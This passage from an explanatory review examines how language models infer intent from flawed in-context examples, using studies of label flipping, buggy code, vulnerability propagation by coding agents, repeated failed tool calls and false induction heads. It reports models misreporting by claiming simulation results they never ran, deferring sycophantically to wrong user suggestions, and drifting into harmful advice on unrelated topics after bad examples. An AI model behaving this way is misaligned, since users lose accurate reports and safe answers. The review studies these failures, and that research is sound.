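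A program that only has to predict the writer's next line, as language models mostly do in training, should predict 22 in either case. A model could therefore predict the writer's next line very well without inferring what the writer wants.

Evidence from outside the examples, such as an instruction, can settle the matter. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) includes the instruction as a factor in Bayes' rule, alongside those for the examples and the question. Suppose the prompt begins "Add the two numbers", and a writer who means addition is 20 times more likely to write this than one who wants an extra 1 added to the sum. The odds favouring the biased writer over the odd rule then rise from 2:1 to 40:1, an increase that no number of example sums could have produced.

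*When Context Misleads* (2026) trains models on prompts of roughly this kind. In one, the model has to count the letter "a" in a sentence, and every example gives the true count plus one. According to the prompt, the examples illustrate a private design that nobody has deployed, and the task is to give the ordinary counter's result. The correct answer is therefore 6, although following the examples would give 7.

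### Why a language model might follow Bayes' rule

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a language model. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that training on ordinary text can produce something equivalent. A document usually keeps to one subject and format. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the text so far which kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind a *concept*, and write the model's prediction as an average over all of them:

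p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The second factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt, which follows from Bayes' rule. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", most of the probability goes to concepts in which a nationality follows a name. The model then completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". It uses the examples only to infer which of the concepts it had already learned applies.

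A prompt differs from the training text, where "German" would rarely come just before "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become as accurate as possible, as the number of examples grows, if the true concept θ* is *distinguishable* from every other concept θ:

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the average evidence that one example provides for θ* over θ, summed over its words or symbols. The terms on the right allow for the unnatural joins between examples. When the odd rule is true, an answer provides on average 0.94 × log 95 ≈ 4.3 units of evidence against ordinary addition but none against the biased writer, so the pair of the odd rule and the biased writer fails the condition.

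The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the true concept is among those in that text. Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts and used it to train both Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Both learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the data were crucial to this. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that none of this proves that models handle everyday prompts the same way.

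The account does offer an explanation of why random labels often did little harm. Random labels remove only one of several sources of evidence about the task, as Stanford AI Lab points out in a post.

### Retrieving a known task, then learning the one shown

A model that could only choose among familiar tasks would never pick up a rule that was missing from its training text. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, describe how the same inference can both retrieve a known task and learn a new one. They suppose that training tasks come in groups, each clustered around a typical member. In their mathematics, a task is a list of weights that turns an input x into an output, and the ideal prediction is

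x · Σ π_m w_m

where π_m is the current probability of group m and w_m is the current estimate of its typical task. Examples change both. They raise the probability of the group that fits best, and they pull each group's estimate towards the task in the prompt.

When the tasks within each group are very similar, a few examples mostly change the probabilities, so the learner retrieves the nearest familiar task. Many examples also change the estimates, so the learner picks up the task it has been shown. Task recognition and task learning, which Pan and colleagues separated, thus become two stages of one calculation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) similarly describes the behaviour of small models trained on mixtures of tasks as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors.

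Lin and Lee tested the idea on GPT-4 with their own version of the addition puzzle. Each example showed two numbers between 10 and 99 with "(?)" between them, followed by their sum plus one. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that fitted each rule.

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
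| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With no examples, GPT-4 often replied that it did not know the operation. After one or two examples it settled on addition, even though every answer it saw was one more than the sum. Given "73(?)80=154" and "59(?)22=82", it answered 151 for 54 and 97. By eight examples it had mostly switched to adding the extra one. Ye and colleagues, who left the plus sign visible and gave 32 examples, also found that models learn to add the extra one.

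The ideal learner with a 1% prior was already 99% sure of the odd rule after two examples. GPT-4's slower start doesn't prove that its inference was bad, since its prior could be lower or its allowance for slips larger. The later figures are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because an ideal learner choosing between two fixed rules would multiply the odds by the same factor with each example. If the shares of GPT-4's answers roughly reflect its odds, each extra example multiplied the odds for the odd rule by about 3.5 between two and four examples, by 1.5 between four and eight, and by only 1.05 between eight and sixteen.

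Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build this kind of slowing into a formula:

log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, all of which agree, and γ sets how much evidence each provides. The discount α is zero for an ideal learner and larger for one that gives later examples less weight. The resulting probability follows an S-shaped curve, so behaviour changes little at first, then switches quickly, then levels off. The switch comes where the log odds reach zero:

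N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With prior odds of 1 to 99, b is −4.6. If γ is 1.5, an ideal learner switches after about three examples, and one with a discount of 0.5 switches after about nine. With an added term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, the formula predicted the switching points of a Llama model with eight billion weights with a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped the labels on financial news sentences. They fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it describes a model's typical behaviour rather than each reply.

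Discounting later examples can be reasonable. Ten sums from one person who may be miscounting carry less information than ten sums from ten people, but the simple version of Bayes' rule gives them equal weight.

Lin and Lee's account also predicts that a model will eventually stop using the task it retrieved from flawed examples as the flaws accumulate. They repeated Min and colleagues' random-label test with longer prompts, and error rates started to rise again. Error rates did not rise at the same point with correct labels, so prompt length did not cause the increase.

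A model can retrieve the wrong task even when the example is correct. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then "What is the color of banana?" The model retrieved question answering instead of translation and replied in Korean that bananas are yellow. They use the same idea to explain why, in the original GPT-3 tests, accuracy at completing passages fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several.

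### What is a written description worth?

Many prompts describe the task in words as well as showing examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a description as a prior over tasks and measures its worth in demonstrations. A description is worth 10 demonstrations if a learner without it would need 10 more to predict equally well.

They distinguish two properties of a description. *Specificity* is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task, provided it describes the right one. "Write this report as an accountant" leaves a lot open, and a step-by-step procedure leaves little. *Reliability* is the probability that it describes the right task at all, since an instruction may be out of date or belong to another job. Together they give the prior

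p × Q_desc + (1 − p) × Q₀

where p is the reliability, Q_desc is the range of tasks that fit the description, and Q₀ is the range of tasks the learner would expect without one.

To get exact values, Nguyen and colleagues use an artificial task defined by five hidden numbers. Each demonstration multiplies five inputs by the hidden numbers, sums the results and adds random noise. A description gives an estimate of each hidden number. Its specificity is 1/τ², where τ is the typical error in each estimate when the description is relevant, so a τ of 0.1 gives a specificity of 100. The table shows what each of three descriptions is worth to an ideal learner.

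| Description | Worth before any demonstrations | Worth after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and fully reliable | 106 | 103 |
| Equally specific, but with a 10% chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague but fully reliable | 4.7 | 0.45 |

A one-in-ten risk that a description is of the wrong task removes most of its initial value, because such a description can be very far off. In this set-up, the average squared error is 50 with no information. A specific and reliable description reduces it to 0.05, but the 10% risk raises it to about 9.5. Making the description more specific hardly helps, because the learner can't tell whether it applies.

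Demonstrations provide that check. Once they show that the detailed description fits, the learner can use all of its detail, and the description's value rises to 83.5. The vague description has no further detail to use, and after 100 demonstrations it adds almost nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave six language models a simpler task, which was to predict the next number in a series scattered around a hidden average. The prompt stated how widely the numbers scatter, and the description stated a likely value for the average and how precise that value was. If the description is as precise as c demonstrations and gives the value m, the ideal answer after n demonstrations with an average of ȳ is

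(c × m + n × ȳ) / (c + n)

If a description gives 510 and is as precise as 36 demonstrations, and two demonstrations then average 600, weighting each source by its precision gives an estimate of 515. A learner that gave equal weight to the description and the average of the two demonstrations would estimate 555.

None of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of the available value from the most specific descriptions. With reasoning, four of the six models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B) came close to the ideal accuracy. Of the other two, gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse than the ideal when it had only one demonstration.

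In a further test, the prompt warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong. Such a description was worth 5.0 demonstrations to an ideal learner, nearly all of it because the learner could check the description against the numbers. It would have been worth only 0.3 demonstrations to a learner that never revised the 10% estimate. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 gained as much as the ideal learner, and Haiku 5.5 gained about two thirds as much. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 gained the equivalent of about one demonstration.

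These experiments test unreliable descriptions, not flawed examples. The examples vary randomly around the truth, but none of them follows a wrong rule. The reverse test would keep the description true and make the examples doubtful. A prompt could warn of a 10% chance that all the examples come from a different task, and researchers could measure how much less a model relies on examples that contradict the description. A model that can use good examples to check a doubtful description may still fail to use a good description to check doubtful examples, particularly if it already gives examples more weight.

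Nguyen and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the five-number task without telling them how reliable the descriptions were. Networks trained on descriptions that were 90% reliable gave them a weight of about 0.88 even when every description in the test was relevant, and so got only 60% of the available value. The prompt gave them no evidence to correct what they had learned in training. A model that had learned to expect a certain rate of slips could similarly misjudge an unusually careful or careless writer.

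### How far do models depart from the ideal?

Small Transformers trained on artificial tasks can come close to ideal inference. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into the gap between the model and the ideal predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that remains even for the ideal predictor. More examples reduce this uncertainty whichever model is used. General-purpose language models are trained on much messier text, and the evidence that they follow Bayes' rule is weaker.

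One check is whether the order of independent examples matters. It should not, because multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same result. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. If a model generates further data before making a prediction, the prediction should stay the same on average, because the generated data contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this requirement in some settings, mainly when they generated long sequences.

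The order of flawed examples also matters. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), accuracy hardly fell until more than 40% of the examples were wrong. An ideal learner could show the same pattern, because most of the examples were still correct. But errors near the end of the prompt did more harm than errors near the beginning, as in Kossen and colleagues' tests with reversed labels. Order can make a large difference near a tipping point. Suppose a learner gives the second of two examples double weight by squaring its ratio. If the correct sum comes first and the high answer second, the learner gives the odd rule a probability of 49%. In the opposite order, it gives the rule about 0.01%, while an ideal learner gives it 1% in either order.

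*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes what looks like the reverse effect. Small models received examples of one kind of function followed by examples of another. The more examples they received of the first kind, the worse they did on the second, though further examples of the second kind gradually reduced this effect. This alone does not violate Bayes' rule, since a learner that assumes one task per prompt should give weight to the early examples. How quickly the models recovered depended on the order in which the functions appeared in training.

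Accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model follows Bayes' rule, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes. For example, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* The models' choices were often about as good as those of an ideal Bayesian method, but the models failed both the martingale test and a test of whether they responded the same way to records containing the same information. Forcing the models to ignore order did not remove the failures.

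Reasoning makes a large difference here too. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers and an invented protein from experimental results. In the protein task, the prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed for the calculation. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they gave the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal learner's. With reasoning, the three models that support it came very close to the ideal in the simpler version of the protein task, and the best one stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

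A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula and needs a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on it using reasoning alone, but matched the ideal learner when it could write and run code. Models given this version sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run.

These tests measure whether a model can do the calculation once it has the probabilities. A prompt containing four sums does not include its writer's error rate, so the model has to estimate it. A model that put the likelihood ratio at 3 instead of 95 would give the odd rule a probability of 8% instead of 99% after two high answers, even if its arithmetic were correct.

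## Why do models repeat mistakes they could have avoided?

A model that follows reversed labels may be doing what the writer wants, because the writer may be using "negative" to label praise. The writer's intent is clearer when the prompt contains flawed programs or failed commands. Someone who asks for a working program wants it to return correct answers, and an agent gains nothing by repeating a call that has just failed. Researchers can also check whether a model gets the same task right when its prompt contains no mistakes. If it does, lack of ability can't explain why it fails when there is a mistake to copy.

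### Buggy code in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models further trained on public code, and included an early test of this kind. The researchers used 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and tests to check solutions. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three others with either correct or buggy solutions.

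The buggy programs look sensible, and most of them run. One is supposed to list the planets between two planets. It works for Mercury and Uranus, but for Earth and Mercury it returns an empty list instead of Venus, because it only works when the planet nearer the Sun comes first.

Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

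*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still produced more correct programs than smaller ones, even after buggy examples, although the gap between their results after correct and buggy examples was wider. To take invented figures, a small model might solve 20% of the problems after correct examples and 17% after buggy ones, while a large model might solve 60% and 45%. The large model does better in both cases, but its score falls by 15 percentage points instead of three.

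*Inverse Scaling* attributes the gap to training. In the code models learn from, a program that already has bugs is more likely than a clean one to continue with bugs. A model that predicts text well will therefore predict more bugs after bugs, just as it would predict another high answer from the writer who always counts one too many.

The Codex researchers called the result misalignment, which they defined as a model producing B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B. Codex met the first condition, since it wrote better code after good examples. For the second, the researchers assumed that a little more training would teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered another explanation, that unfamiliar input had left the model unable to write good code, but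 thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in public code.

The Codex result does not show whether the new bugs resembled the old ones or whether the code became buggier in general. Later studies of code help answer this, though some measure something other than copying.

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished programs that contained a potential bug. In one of their two datasets, they created the bug by changing an operator. One such bug cut the test pass rate of one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, by more than half. But a model can fail these tests without copying the bug, because the lines it adds may be sound in themselves and still give the wrong result when they build on the altered line.

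*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye et al., 2025) studied places in real Java projects where programmers had made a mistake and later fixed it. The researchers gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the original bug and the fix. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12% of the time, compared with 30% in ordinary code. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44% were identical to the programmer's, and for GPT-4o, 83% were.

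The prompts stopped before the faulty line, so the models cannot have copied the bug from them. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models learned the old bugs in training. Some of these lines may also be easy for anyone to get wrong in the same way, as when a program handles two shapes in turn and the second step uses the first shape again. Either way, a bug that matches one elsewhere in a project is not enough to show that a model copied it without comparing the same task with and without the flawed code.

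### Current coding agents

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* for agents that explore a project, read its files and write new code. They looked at vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit.

In their more controlled test, the agent had to write a new web application in a folder that already contained unrelated applications. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the existing applications, and also tried the task without them. There were 96 such tasks. In the more realistic test, they removed code from a real C or C++ project at a place where programmers had once introduced a memory-safety vulnerability, and asked the agent to fill the gap. They built 20 pairs of project versions, with similar code elsewhere in the project secure in one version and insecure in the other.

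Every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. The share of web applications that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 points lower with insecure existing code than with none. In the C and C++ projects, the average gap between results with secure and insecure existing code was 35.4 points. The baselines differ, because only the second figure compares bad examples with good ones. The C and C++ agents also had a much closer example to follow, because code elsewhere in the project did nearly the same job as the missing piece.

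In another version of the web test, the neighbours contained only vulnerabilities of kinds that could not arise in the new application, and these made little difference to its security. The agents were therefore reproducing particular patterns from the existing code rather than simply becoming careless after reading bad work.

When Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. The experiment supports this explanation, because changing the existing code changed the result. On its own, an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what caused a choice.

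These agents, which included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could usually recognise the mistake. They may still have made it partly because following a project's existing code is normally good practice. Programmers expect new code to match the old in style and structure, and the agents reproduced more vulnerabilities when the prompt told them to follow the existing style. An agent has to separate the convention from the flaw, and the code doesn't mark which is which.

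### Wrong answers earlier in a conversation

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong answer affects a model's next attempt at the same problem. The study tested ten models on ten tasks, including coding, spatial reasoning, multiple-choice exams and open-ended writing. Three of the models were commercial, and the other seven were open models with two to nine billion weights.

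In some prompts, the user suggested the wrong answer by adding "I think the correct answer is" to the question, followed by that answer. In others, the conversation contained earlier replies in which the model appeared to have given the wrong answer, and the user then asked the question again without saying whether those replies were right. For open questions, the researchers used the mistake the model made most often on its own, and for multiple-choice questions they picked a wrong option at random.

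The table shows how the commercial models did on 43 problems about the shapes, positions and intersections of objects.

| Model | No wrong answer | Wrong answer in two earlier replies | Wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

A wrong answer lowered the models' scores by an average of about 38% of their original value, or roughly 21 percentage points. The loss varied widely. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its score in both conditions, while Claude lost 6% in one and 19% in the other.

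In coding, the average relative loss was 40%. It was 36% when the wrong program appeared in five earlier replies and 45% when the user suggested it. For each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that it had failed at the first attempt, so these results provide little evidence about programs a model could reliably write.

Models did worse after more wrong replies. Nam and colleagues gave three of the open models between one and five wrong replies and averaged the results over six multiple-choice tests. One wrong reply lowered scores by 10% to 42%, and five lowered them by 24% to 62%. This is odd, because a person who heard the same question five times in a conversation would probably start to suspect that the earlier answers were wrong.

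The bad replies led the models towards a particular wrong answer, rather than just confusing them into guessing. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, 65% to 94% of the open models' wrong answers after five bad replies were the planted one. If their errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong options, the figure would have been 33%. When the models answered the same question 50 times, their answers also varied much less after the bad replies than before.

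### Losing problems they could solve

A model that could only guess the answer loses little by following a wrong suggestion. Nam and colleagues found that a mistake in the prompt can also make a model fail at problems it could otherwise solve, which is more worrying.

Each model attempted every problem 50 times, with and without the wrong answer, to test whether the problems it solved reliably alone were also the ones it solved after seeing the wrong answer. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was only 0.13 when the wrong answer appeared in earlier replies and 0.22 when a user suggested it, so its success on a problem alone barely predicted its success with the wrong answer present. The correlations were also fairly low for most of the open models and tended to weaken as wrong replies accumulated.

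For Claude and Gemini the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.74, so they mostly still did best on the problems they were already good at. Ability gave these models some protection, and it also protected some small models, at least on easy questions. After five wrong replies, the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell only from 97% to 95% on school science questions, but from 41% to 15% on graduate-level ones.

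The overall scores alone show that some models wrongly answered questions they could otherwise get right. Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, answered 86% of the school science questions correctly with no wrong replies in its prompt and 50% with five. At least 36% of the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong.

### Suggestions and demonstrations

Suggesting an answer is different from giving a demonstration. The model may defer to the user, which researchers call sycophancy, or treat the suggestion as evidence, which can be reasonable. Suppose that users who suggest an answer to a four-option question name the right option 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A model that is 60% sure of option A, with the rest spread evenly, should switch to B if the user suggests it, because B's probability rises to 52%. A model that is 95% sure of A should stay with A, because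 A's probability falls only to 86%. Following a suggestion is a clear failure only when the model had good reason to be confident.

Deference to the user can't explain the whole effect, because replies attributed to the models themselves had a similar effect. Nam and colleagues also asked the commercial models to agree or disagree with controversial claims, such as whether employers should track their staff. The models normally gave their less common answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% on average when the user argued for that answer, and to 28% when it appeared in earlier replies that the researchers had written and presented as the model's own.

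Both of Nam's conditions also differ from a demonstration because the wrong answer in the prompt answers the same question the model has to solve, so the model can repeat it word for word. A demonstration solves a different problem, so the model can only copy its flaw by applying it to a new case. The table compares the kinds of mistake these studies used.

| Where the mistake appears | What the model must do to repeat it | Other reasons it might do so |
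|---|---|---|
| The user's suggested answer | Repeat the answer | Deference, or trust in what the user knows |
| Its own earlier reply to the same question | Repeat the answer | Staying consistent with what it said |
| Existing code in a project | Write the same flaw into new code | Following the project's conventions |
| A solved example of another problem | Apply the same kind of flaw to a new problem | Inferring that the writer wants it |

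The Codex experiment is the only one so far in this section that used true demonstrations, though Sun's coding agents come close. The drops of 38% to 40% that Nam and colleagues found do not measure the effect of a flawed example.

A small part of their study does show models learning a method from flawed code. The researchers gave the models unusual solutions to five programming problems, which they meant to be correct, to see whether the models would stop looking for others. One solution used recursion, in which a function calls itself. As printed in the paper, the function is named "recursion" but tries to call itself "solve", so the program would crash. The researchers don't mention this error. When the user suggested this solution, GPT-4.1 and Claude adopted the recursive method in all 50 attempts. The answers printed for both models call the function by the right name.

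In these two answers, the models adopted the method and fixed the mistake. But a missing function name is among the easiest bugs to notice. A wrong answer to a spatial puzzle is harder to notice because someone has to work through the problem to tell it from a right one.

### An agent's own failed calls

An agent that calls software tools has better information than the models in Nam's conversations, because it gets an error message when an attempt fails. Small agents often repeat the failed attempt anyway. *Feedback That Backfires* describes an agent that had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the distance correctly but wrote the save command in a form the software would not accept. It then sent exactly the same command until it ran out of steps, five times in all.

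To measure this tendency, the study compares the probability of a failed call before and after the failure enters the agent's record:

G = log P(call | record before the failure) − log P(call | record after the failure)

If the error message works as intended, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models in the study, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. When the models had four possible calls to choose from, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When they always wrote the most probable next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure.

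An obvious explanation is that small models don't understand error messages. To test it, the study replaced the message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. This splits the total effect into two parts:

−G = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

For the largest model, the total effect was 13.9 on a natural-log scale, of which the call's presence accounted for 11.7 and the error message for 2.2. Across the study, the call's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made the problem slightly worse in these tool-calling tasks, perhaps because it named the tool again. In a second set of tasks, where models repaired short programs, Python's error messages made the faulty program slightly less likely, but having the program in the record had a far larger effect.

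Other variations support the same explanation. Making the error message shorter or more helpful had no clear effect on the probability of a repeat, but quoting the failed call in the message increased it. A second failure of the same call increased it further. The correct call usually shares most of its words with the failed one, so it also became more likely after a failure, but by much less than the failed call did.

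These results fit the idea that models copy text from their prompts even when they are told it is wrong. However, the results come from very small models. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. A line fitted through all six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. It is unknown whether the best current models behave this way at all.

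### How one error leads to others

A model can also go wrong after a mistake without repeating it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long task made of very easy steps. The prompt listed common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

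If a model got each step right with the same probability p, it would complete t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it could complete with an even chance of success would be

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The best model in this test, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below one half within 15 steps, so its accuracy must have dropped during the run.

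Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own errors could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues gave models conversations in which they had altered a chosen share of the earlier totals to be wrong, then measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

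Longer histories and past errors both reduced accuracy. With a perfect history, some models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, although the largest, with over 200 billion weights, were almost perfect. As the share of wrong totals in the history grew, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect has the same source as in-context learning. A model that has learned to continue its prompt in the most likely way will use good examples at the start, but also continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The explanation of the Codex result in *Inverse Scaling* is similar.

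Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not protect them in this way. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The reasoning models also worked through each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

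The second reason may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 40% of its score on Nam's spatial problems even though it could reason before answering. The wrong answer in Nam's task is a reply to the current question, so a model that considers it at all may end up building an argument for it. In the running-total task, an earlier answer belongs to an earlier question, and the model can do the new step without it.

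### Does the model have the right answer before it gives the wrong one?

The agents that recognised their own vulnerabilities had the relevant knowledge but showed it only when someone asked for a review. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked inside models for signs of the right answer as the models produced wrong ones.

They went back to classification and gave models up to 40 examples with consistently wrong labels. In one task, every vegetable might be labelled "sport" and every sport "animal". With three or more categories, a model that copies the errors will choose differently from one that is confused. GPT-J, which has six billion weights, copied them. After 40 examples, it chose the label that the false examples implied about twice as often as it had at the start.

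A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, h, for every word or part of a word in the text. After the last layer, L, a final step turns the numbers into a score for each possible next word:

scores = W × normalise(h_L)

Here W is a fixed table of weights, and "normalise" puts the numbers on a standard scale. Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same final step to the numbers from earlier layers. This shows what the model would answer if it stopped partway.

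In the early layers, accuracy differed little between correct and false examples. At a certain depth the two cases separated sharply, with accuracy still rising after correct examples but starting to fall after false ones. For a given model, this happened at about the same depth in almost every task. In GPT-J it happened between layers 13 and 14, and after false examples the answer at layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one of the datasets.

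The researchers called this "overthinking". They found it in all 11 models they tested, but its average size over 14 datasets varied between models.

| Model | False labels, whole model | False labels, late layers switched off | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, late layers switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
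| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Switching off the late layers restored ten points of accuracy in GPT-J, with little loss when the labels were correct. The gain for GPT-NeoX was under one point, which is within the margin of error.

### The parts that copy false labels

Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier parts of the text. Switching off only the attention heads in GPT-J's late layers helped as much as switching off those layers entirely, while switching off the layers' other main component, which processes each word separately, hardly helped. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for individual heads that carry false labels from the examples to the answer.

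Earlier research had found "induction heads", which match the current passage to a similar earlier one and make the model more likely to continue in the same way. Halawi and colleagues looked for *false induction heads*, which do something similar with labels. Suppose the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model must then label beet. A false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and makes "sport" more likely.

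They gave each head a score:

score = attention to labels of the same category − (attention to labels of other categories) / (number of labels − 1)

If there are three labels and a head puts 60% of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 10% on the other labels, its score for beet is 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equal numbers of each category scores zero. High-scoring heads appeared at about the depth where true and false examples separated.

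The score measures only where a head attends, so the researchers tested the heads' effect by removing the five highest-scoring ones in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. On average, this closed 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correct examples and its accuracy with false ones, and accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the five using one toy task with vegetables, sports and animals, yet removing them helped across 14 other datasets, so these heads seem to copy labels in general.

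Even so, most of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must also contribute. When only half of the labels were wrong, which is closer to an ordinary flawed prompt, removing the five heads closed 15% of the gap.

Another of Halawi's tests suggests that the middle layers encode the usual meaning of the labels, not the fact that the examples are wrong. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the answers from these layers were no better than chance. The model may therefore repeat the mistakes without having detected them.

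This resembles the division between task recognition and task learning, which *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* traced to different heads. The false induction heads may be part of the task-learning mechanism, since they use the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt, but neither study tested whether they are.

If they do, removing the heads would make a model rely more on the usual task without making it better at inferring intent. That helps when the labels are mistakes but hurts when the writer wants an unusual labelling. For example, a head that copies "sport" as the label for a vegetable would be useful if the writer had chosen "sport" as a code word for vegetables. To check whether removal does harm, Halawi and colleagues used correct labels, which agree with the usual meanings, so their test could not detect this problem.

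## Can a model infer the wrong intention from an example?

A model given the example "12, 7 gives 20" may wrongly infer that the writer wants false answers, and reply 35 to "16, 5". Copied mistakes are easier to predict, because anyone who checks the examples can see what a model might repeat. A wrong inference about the writer can cause mistakes in subjects that the examples never mention.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

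In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families 16 examples of bad advice from one field (finance, medicine or extreme sports), followed by questions about something else. In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the reply recommends cryptocurrencies. The 48 test questions covered topics such as hangovers and roof repairs, and the researchers left out any from the same field as the examples. GPT-4o graded the answers.

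In another version, the examples were popular misconceptions and superstitions, such as the belief that knowing a person's true name lets you curse them. The researchers removed any examples that seemed dangerous. The table shows how often seven of the models then gave a coherent but harmful answer.

| Model | After 16 pieces of bad advice | After 16 false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
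| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
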